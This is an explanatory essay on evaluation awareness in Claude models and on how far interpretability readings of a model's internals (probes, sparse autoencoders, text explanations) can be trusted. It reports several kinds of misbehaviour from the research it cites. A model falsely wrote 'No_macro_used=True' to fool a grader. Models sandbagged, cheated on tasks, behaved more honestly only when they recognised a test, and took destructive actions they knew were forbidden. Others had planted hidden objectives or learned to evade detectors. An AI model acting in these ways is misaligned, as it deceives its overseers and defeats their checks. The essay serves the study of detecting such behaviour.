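Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, mentioned being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of developers' findings, attributes much of the increase to more refusals and changes in their wording. The clear mentions of testing were mostly in extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model was told that a rogue AI had stolen it. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's activations suggested that it considered the possibility of a test without mentioning it.

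Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a training task that the model had to complete without using macros, which are shortcuts that run a series of commands. The model used a macro anyway, but included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its answer. Anyone who read the answer carefully could see that the line was false. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested a possible motive, because they referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. The model's written reasoning contained none of this.

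This reading is plausible but less well supported than the one in the odd-number experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the general idea by steering a different model, Opus 4.6, on a much simpler task. That experiment shows that descriptions of this kind can correspond to something that affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that this particular description was right.

When researchers suppressed the representations of being tested in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. AllThings.How reports that Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of transcripts in the basic behavioural audit. If Anthropic had relied on such statements, it might have concluded that test awareness was no longer much of a problem.

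The model that produced the fewest statements about being tested was also the one whose honesty seemed to depend most on recognising a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this finding needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it. The company also used Mythos Preview to review a nearly final draft of the assessment. The review cited the time pressure on the researchers and the open questions about test awareness.

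### Claude Mythos 5: did it know it was breaking the rules?

In behavioural tests, Claude Mythos 5 was slightly less well behaved than Mythos Preview, about as well behaved as Opus 4.8, and better behaved than all other earlier Claude models. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic reports that the model's internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. Without that evidence, the actions could have been mistakes by a model that didn't realise they were off limits.

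This difference could affect how a developer responds. Clearer instructions might help a model that misinterprets the rules, but they would probably do less for one that represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway. That representation might have no effect on the model's actions, or it might be preventing even worse ones. Researchers could test this by strengthening or suppressing the representation and counting how often the model takes destructive actions.

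Mythos 5 also thought about being graded, at rates Anthropic calls significant, and didn't always say so. This is a slightly different concern from awareness of a safety test, because a model that thinks about a grader during training may learn to produce work that satisfies the grader instead of the user, and could keep doing so after release, when nobody is testing it.

Test awareness doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. The internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic found only modest effects on its behaviour. Even a perfectly accurate probe for test awareness would therefore have been a poor guide to how differently Sonnet 5 behaved outside tests.

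By 2026, Anthropic was using internal evidence mainly to judge how far it could trust its behavioural tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the analyses of internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", next to a section on deliberate underperformance. In medical testing, a test used to supplement an existing one in this way is called an add-on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among the limitations of its risk assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

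### Claude Mythos 5.2: how much did awareness change?

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to separate test awareness that influenced the model from test awareness that didn't. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign of test awareness in the model's internals. Scores from 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak, or that the awareness wasn't connected to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or more meant the evidence linked the awareness to a specific choice or action.

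The 43% mentioned earlier for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more. That share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which included transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

The scoring addresses the right question, but a judge who links awareness to a choice is still interpreting a transcript, which is weaker evidence than suppressing the awareness and finding that the choice changes. The choice might also be harmless, as when a model recognises a test and decides to give a more careful explanation.

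cheema, whose complaint about the missing effect on behaviour is the more important one, also criticises the system card for confusing wording and for disclosing only some of the results, which make it unclear how common the awareness was. Anthropic's own guidance for Claude permits it to notice a test but encourages it to behave the same way regardless. The 43% figure measures how often awareness played a part in a choice, not how far the model fell short of that aim.

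To estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use, we need to know the size and direction of test awareness's effect on misbehaviour, not just how often awareness shapes a choice. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 audit transcripts, and test awareness shapes a choice in 43 of the 100. If awareness made no difference to misbehaviour, the rate in real use might also be about 2%. If it prevented all misbehaviour in the 43, both cases came from the other 57, and the rate might be about 3.5%. If the model misbehaved both times because it treated the situation as unreal, the rate could be close to zero.

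An outside researcher measured one such effect in Claude Fable 5.2 without looking inside the model. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a programming task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

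The experiment took a couple of days and covered one obviously artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A model may also respond differently to being told about a test than to working it out for itself. Still, changing one sentence in the prompt was enough to produce the kind of number cheema wanted.

### What have other developers found?

OpenAI has also studied the effect through behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if the models were behaving better for evaluators.

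The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, while telling it an incorrect one lowered it. This may help explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hinted at its purpose. It also suggests that what a model thinks the test is about may matter most, and that a probe for "this is a test" might miss it.

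Evidence about Meta's Muse Spark comes mainly from its written reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts Apollo's finding that the model mentioned being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. It named Apollo and METR as possible testers, and it sometimes underperformed on purpose so that its developer would still release it. No one needed to read its activations to discover this.

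The closest work to Anthropic's uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes using linear probes to find activations related to test awareness, then steering several models towards or away from it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a Microsoft Research page describing the same approach, reports that test awareness significantly affected how safely the models behaved, and that the effect varied between models. Anthropic's finding that awareness mattered more in Opus 4.7 than in Sonnet 5 fits this pattern.

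Outsiders generally cannot repeat Anthropic's work on Claude, because they don't have its weights. They can test the method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and natural language autoencoders for several open-weight models. But when Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 internally represented an action as transgressive, other researchers mostly have to trust the company. By contrast, Wehler and Preskorn could send their own blood samples to the company that sold VeriPsych.

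## How far can readings of a model's internals be trusted?

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested probes, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders on open-weight models. All three have failed some of these tests, often in ways familiar to biological psychiatrists.

### Do probes work on new data?

A probe is of little use if it works only on text that resembles its training examples. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI*, a 2026 position paper, reports a pilot study of this problem with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google. The study compared a linear probe with predictions based on features of the model's behaviour, using the Brier score:

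Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

On unfamiliar data, the behavioural features scored 0.104 and the probe scored 0.501, where lower is better. A forecaster who was always completely certain but right only half the time would score about the same as the probe, and always answering 50% would have scored better. This is weak evidence about probes in general, because it comes from one probe on one small model, in a paper that argues against demanding mechanistic understanding.

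*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering eight earlier probes for lies and deception. Three open-weight models each answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which gave 8,916 answers. Most of the probes seemed to work well on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

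However, the false answers always followed instructions to play a character, and the true ones never did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of another, based on Cooney, Africa and Irving's *Did you lie?* (2026), fell from 0.901 to 0.328. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the true answers as the lies.

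This isn't obviously a mistake, because a true answer is out of character for a flat-earther, and a model that plays one on request isn't deceiving anyone. The results of a simpler test are harder to defend. The researchers told a model to answer sums in square brackets, then compared a wrong answer that followed the instruction ("[11]" for 7 + 6) with a correct one that didn't ("(13)"). All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers in square brackets as more truthful. They had partly been detecting whether the model followed instructions, much as the dexamethasone test partly detected how unwell people were.

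The cause seems to be the training data, in which honest answers are usually also obedient. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with added examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, and it scored 0.976 on the comparison the other probes had failed. But there are probably more confusions to find. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the *Did you lie?* probe scored almost perfectly on the sums and on two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instructions.

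Even a perfect score may not show that a probe detects lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored 1.000 on each of the other two. But each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template used to prompt the lies.

The best evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood, from 28 kinds of source, and trained more complex probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on models they had instructed to pursue a secret side task while doing ordinary computer work. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the models'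 actions but not their reasoning.

That advantage is small, but in another of their experiments the probe detected lies that a reader could not have. Two models denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to narrow training data and simple probes.

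*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favours probes aimed at particular kinds of deception over a single general one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that one probe can cover several kinds if its training data is varied enough. But their data is largely artificial, and they aimed only to detect statements that a model believes are false, while a model can also deceive with statements that are true but misleading.

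They chose this narrow target partly because deception is hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, ones they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Depression researchers similarly lack a dependable reference standard.

### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

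If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, two of them trained on the same model should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both versions. The biotypes of depression were similarly unstable, since leaving out one patient could move others to a different group.

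Later work makes this less alarming for common concepts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The others are mostly active on rare details of wording, and individually they make little difference. Groups of them cover the same region of the space of activations in each version but divide it differently, as two surveyors might map one field with grids at different angles. The findings are less reassuring for safety work, because a feature for a rare fault could easily be among the rarely active ones that change from run to run.

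Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 on whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. These included requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to handle new jailbreaks better than ordinary linear probes, because a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

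Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

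The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing similar disappointments elsewhere. It still found the autoencoders useful for exploring data. For example, they had revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe might have learned to detect that instead of harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods.

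*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for these failures. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally seem respectable, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

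Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts were random or had to stay close to random starting values. The partly random versions did about as well on the usual measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. Normal autoencoders may still find something meaningful that the partly random ones don't, but these scores are poor evidence of it.

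### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal was related to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes. If researchers test 10,000 of them, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of a false positive, about ten will seem active by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of these false positives, but many studies at the time didn't do this.

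*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with BERT, an early language model. Replacing all of BERT's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, yet a probe on the randomised network's activations could still guess better than chance whether a film review was positive. Psychiatry's closest equivalent is Dinga and colleagues' finding that shuffled data could produce correlations between brain measurements and symptoms as high as 0.99.

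The probe's success has a less mysterious explanation than the salmon's. A random network still turns different words into different activations, and words such as "wonderful" give the answer away. To find out what BERT's training had added, the researchers compared the real network with 100 scrambled copies, using

*p* = (1 + number of scrambled copies that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (1 + number of scrambled copies)

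If none of the 100 scrambled copies does as well as the real network, *p* is about 0.01, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Probes on every layer of the real BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the scrambled copies. Only the middle layers did significantly better at identifying parts of speech. In another model, probes predicted the location of places from their names, and the final layers clearly did better than those of the scrambled copies. The model had therefore learned some geographical information, although much of what the probes found was already present in the encoding of the names.

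A probe that detects sentiment from the words alone could still be a good sentiment detector. A deception probe that worked this way would be less useful, because people want one for cases where the lie isn't apparent from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal experiment is valuable partly because it rules out detection from the words alone.

Other methods have also produced false positives. Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in transformers with random weights, and Méloux and colleagues found circuits in random networks.

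### Can several explanations fit the same network?

A trained network contains something to explain, but researchers may find more than one explanation that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network takes an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy *X*. The output is 1 if either part is 1, so it always equals *X*.

Suppose a model has two circuits, A and B, and either can produce the correct output alone. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still correct, and concludes that A is the circuit responsible. Another switches off A and reaches the same conclusion about B. Both explanations correctly predict every output and are equally simple, so researchers can't use accuracy or simplicity to choose between them.

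A different experiment distinguishes between the explanations. If the researchers force A to be 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which can't happen if B alone is responsible. Forcing B to be 1 likewise shows that A alone isn't responsible, so only the explanation that includes both parts fits both results.

When there are only two parts, it is easy to see which experiment to do. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which changes would reveal them. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that parts outside it may handle unusual cases. Those cases may be the important ones for safety.

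Psychiatrists likewise need interventions, such as treating insomnia, to find out whether a patient's symptoms share a cause or cause one another.

### Invented detail in text explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false statements in their autoencoders' descriptions "confabulations", a term psychiatrists use for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, a description of its activations named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

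The researchers checked many such claims against the original text. About 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. More training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The claims that matter for safety are about what the model is thinking, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't check those directly. Training only rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation.

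*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test, found that how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations is a poor guide to whether its descriptions are true. The researchers trained two autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They started one with the usual summaries of the text by Claude, and the other with false descriptions that they had told Claude to write.

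| Starting descriptions | Variation captured by the rebuilt activations | Claims judged plausible at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The two rebuilt activations almost equally well, though nearly everything the second one wrote was false. One likely reason is that both usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word may contain much of the information needed to rebuild the activation. Training had even made the first one less truthful, as the share of its claims that were plausible started at 21% and fell.

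Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description. The sentence disappeared early in training because it was the same every time and took up space that could have held information useful for rebuilding the activation.

The small autoencoders' descriptions were much less accurate than those from Anthropic's, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to Claude. But the amount of variation an autoencoder captures is still not a reliable guide to whether its descriptions are true. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 captured less of the variation (61%) than the small ones, yet far more of its claims were true. A description of a model's hidden motive therefore needs separate support, such as the steering in the odd-number experiment.

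### How many alarms would be right?

Even if a detector has none of these faults, most of its alarms could be false when the behaviour it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a model hides a serious error in one of every 10,000 conversations, and a developer runs a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity on a million conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
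| Hidden error | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hidden error | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Doctors would have the same problem if they screened the general public for anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis.

High scores in research papers can hide this. The probe that separated true from false denials had an AUROC of 0.995, but at the threshold that flagged 94% of the lies, it also flagged 3% of the honest answers. If it performed equally well on these million conversations, about 0.3% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

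The hypothetical detector would still be useful for screening, since it narrows a million conversations to about 10,000 and misses only one of the hidden errors. A second check could then examine the flagged conversations. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about half of the conversations flagged by both would contain a hidden error. But two probes trained on similar data might well make the same mistakes, so the second check should probably be a different method or a person. The developer shouldn't treat a single alarm as proof that the model misbehaved.

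### What would make a reading more trustworthy?

Researchers found most of these failures by running controls, and many controls are simple. They can shuffle the labels, scramble the network or try a simpler method, often without retraining the model. Controls can also help improve the tools. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, used what they had learned about obedience to build a better probe. But a control rules out only the problem it was designed for, so scrambling BERT would not have revealed that lie detectors were responding to obedience.

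Causal interventions are a stronger reply to the complaint that probes only find correlations. Barez and colleagues describe two basic measures. The necessity of a part is the share of the model's performance on some behaviour that disappears when researchers remove the part:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part ÷ original performance)

A part's necessity is the share of its performance that a model loses when researchers remove that part. If the model's success rate falls from 80% of tasks to 20%, the part's necessity is 1 − (20 ÷ 80), or 0.75. Sufficiency is the share of the original performance that remains when researchers disable everything except that part.

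A single measure can mislead. In the two-part network above, A has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because B takes over when A is removed. A researcher who only removed each part in turn would conclude that neither did anything. Interventions also need controls, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders edited a model as well as normal ones did. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of removing a part with that of removing random parts of the same size, and checking that the intervention doesn't disturb unrelated behaviours.

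These tests are part of a broader evaluation framework that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026. They complain that researchers use incompatible measures, often select favourable examples, and leave out simple comparisons. They propose judging every method on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts rated as important really affect the behaviour? | A part gets a high rating, but changing it does nothing |
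| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | An autoencoder discards information about harmful intent |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random start, different settings or rewording? | Only 30% of features recur |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | A probe's direction affects obedience more than honesty |
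| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors? | A text description is convincing but false |

Under the framework, researchers first define the behaviour and choose baselines, such as random directions. They then run the method several times with different settings, measure all five dimensions, and report failures as well as successes. Barez and colleagues admit that this takes a lot of resources, that the pass marks would be somewhat arbitrary, and that a method might do well on one task and badly on another.

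The framework would have caught several of the failures described here, and its demand for baselines is probably its most useful part. Like Robins and Guze's checks on psychiatric diagnoses, though, it has no rule for what to conclude when its dimensions disagree. Good results also may not last, because training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave found in 2025 that such training sometimes produced models that evaded the detector instead of becoming honest. None of the proposed measures covers false alarms in ordinary use, so a developer who wanted to rely on a probe as a monitor would have to measure those separately, on conversations like the ones it will monitor.

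## What can researchers do with a model that psychiatrists cannot do with a patient?

Researchers found many of the faults in probes and autoencoders by doing experiments that nobody could do on a patient. In one experiment, they replaced BERT's weights with random numbers 100 times and probed every copy. AI researchers have several such advantages over psychiatrists, and a few disadvantages.

### Recording, copying and altering

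A brain scan measures blood flow in small volumes of tissue, each containing tens of thousands of neurons, but a researcher who has a model's weights can record every number the model computes. This almost eliminates measurement error, which was a problem for the dexamethasone test because different kits gave different cortisol levels.

Researchers can also run the same model again from the same starting point. A patient remembers the first interview during the second, but nothing carries over between a model's runs unless someone gives it the transcript. This made it easy for Anthropic's researchers to change "vodka" to "champagne" and check whether Opus 4.6 still replied in Russian.

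Finally, researchers can alter any part of a model and then restore it. Neuroscientists learn what parts of the human brain do largely from strokes, injuries and surgery, which rarely affect only the part they want to study. The essay *Behavioral and Mechanistic* describes a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, and held it at ten times its usual maximum. The model then brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and wrote love stories about cars crossing it.

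However, copies of one model count as a single subject. Ten thousand runs of a model reveal a lot about that model but little about others, just as ten thousand scans of one patient would reveal little about other patients. Marek and colleagues could draw on scans of about 50,000 people. Researchers who want to know whether a marker works across leading AI models have far fewer models to study, and many of those are closely related.

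### Planting a fault

Researchers' largest advantage is that they can give a model a fault on purpose. Tests for depression are hard to validate because the reference standard is usually a psychiatrist's diagnosis, which may be wrong. Researchers who train a model to flatter its users know what is wrong with it, so they can check whether a new method finds the fault.

Researchers commonly plant a fault in a model by training it on conversations in which an assistant behaves in the faulty way, or on invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. Models often admit to planted faults when asked, so researchers may then train the models not to.

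This reference standard still depends partly on behaviour, because researchers have to confirm that the training worked. But they know which situations bring out the fault, and the people testing the detection methods don't. For example, some models underperform unless the prompt contains a password. Anyone with the password can prove that the model is hiding an ability, but the testers have to find this out without it.

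### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic tested human investigators on a model with a planted fault. The model's hidden objective was to please reward models, even at the user's expense. Reward models score another model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, the developers first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes and not telling people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

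Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it, despite extensive efforts.

The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, which the fourth lacked, and the training data may have mattered more. The result may therefore be weaker evidence for interpretability than is often assumed. Sparse autoencoders did help to reveal the objective, but in a later version of the game with automated investigators, they helped only if they had themselves been trained on the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders may have been a complicated way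 of searching for text that revealed the objective.

Natural language autoencoders did better, even without that help. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to an automated investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained the autoencoders only on general text. Anthropic reports that the investigator found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. It typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the autoencoder's output describing this as a known bias of reward models.

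This is better evidence for reading internals than the original game, because the investigator had no training data to search. Still, the investigator failed in at least 85% of attempts. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time, but someone would then have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The researchers also had some help from knowing the answer, since they read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced descriptions of some of the model's odd preferences, but none that mentioned reward models. Someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

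Planted faults also help researchers improve their tools. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests around tasks such as catching a model that silently makes something up. The autoencoders improved on every test early in training, but longer training made them worse on some. A developer without known answers to check against might have assumed that more training was always better.

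### Do internals beat behavioural tools?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. The researchers planted 14 kinds of fault, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. The faults included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the fault each time, and one correct guess was enough.

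With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was behavioural. A second model wrote many document openings, and the model under study continued them. The next two best tools were also behavioural. The table gives the average effect, in percentage points, of adding one of five tools that use the model's internals.

| How researchers planted the fault | Model learned from good examples not to confess | Model learned from good and bad examples |
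|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the fault | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations showing the fault | About 0 | −3.8 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Steering models towards honesty made the investigator much less successful (22.3%), because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. In other cases, using internals helped a lot. When one model was biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With each of two behavioural tools, it found the bias in 15.

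Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator discovered this by having the model write the user's messages instead of its own. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a lead. None of the internals-based tools helped to find the behaviour.

Some of these failures were the investigator's. A sparse autoencoder showed that one model was representing the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, because the model's flaw was writing code that passed only the specific tests it was given, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tool.

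Internals-based methods have done better in comparisons where models keep a specific secret or give misleading explanations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that activation oracles beat all other internals-based tools on three such tasks, and matched or beat the best behavioural method on two of them. *Pando* (2026) varied whether models explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internals-based method. When they were misleading or absent, some internals-based methods helped, particularly those that estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision.

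In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether investigators could identify models that underperform on purpose. One team planted this fault in some models, and another tried to work out which ones. The investigators mostly failed. Probes for deception gave better evidence than the models' answers, but also raised false alarms about harmless models, which the first team had given distracting habits such as using double negatives.

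The most effective method was to train each model briefly on a correct answer to a question like those in the test. This restored the underperforming models to their full ability, though it also improved some of the harmless ones. Nobody could do this to a patient, but it isn't a way of reading a model's internals either, because the investigators changed the weights without needing to understand them and then measured behaviour.

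Access to internals therefore hasn't consistently beaten good behavioural tools. It seems most useful when a model's own account is unreliable, which is also when behavioural tests are weakest. But we can't rely on this, because the internals-based tools did more harm than good on average with the best-concealed models in *AuditBench*.

Auditors may not need a sophisticated method to find a fault that a model doesn't conceal. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated investigator identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones.

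### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Psychiatric researchers can stress a mouse until it gives up swimming sooner than an unstressed mouse, and test drugs on it, but the mouse may not have anything like human depression. Similarly, a model that learns a fault from a few thousand examples may differ from one that develops the same fault during ordinary training.

One concern is that planting a fault leaves evidence of its own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects and found that comparing their activations with the original model's could reveal what the training was about. A tool that relies on these traces detects the planting rather than the fault.

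In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a habit in a model matters. They used seven methods to give small models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools should then have worked about equally well on all of them.

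How often activation oracles identified the habit depended on how the model had acquired it. They identified it in 41.1% of cases when the researchers had trained it in directly, but in only 16.3% when the model had learned it from the outputs of another model that had it. When the researchers mixed the habit into a normal stage of the model's training, which is probably the most realistic method, the oracles identified it in 10.8% of cases. The order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods weren't mainly due to luck.

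The best results also came from comparing the model with a version from before the training. When a fault arises naturally, developers often have no such version, because they may not know when the fault began.

Planting a defect can also damage the model, which makes tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined one published set of models with planted defects and found that the models had become worse at conversation and written reasoning. When they planted the same defects more gently, a tool for translating activations into words improved most on the models that recovered most. They then audited 163 models with planted medical biases. All three tools that use model internals helped to uncover a bias about race, but steering made a bias about age harder to find.

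A more basic problem is that the planted fault may be the wrong kind. Smith and colleagues had hoped that models with planted defects would provide clear examples of deception. They became less hopeful because ordinary fine-tuning trains what a model does, not what it believes. A model that learns to give wrong answers may do so by simple reflex, without intending to mislead anyone.

Planted faults can also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform need not write out a plan to do so, whereas a model that decided to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefits on planted faults carry over to natural ones. Researchers would be sensible to plant each fault in many ways and distrust any tool that works on only one version. Even then, a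 tool's success on planted faults would be weaker evidence than finding natural faults and confirming them independently, as Anthropic did when it traced Opus 4.6's replies in Russian to faulty training data.

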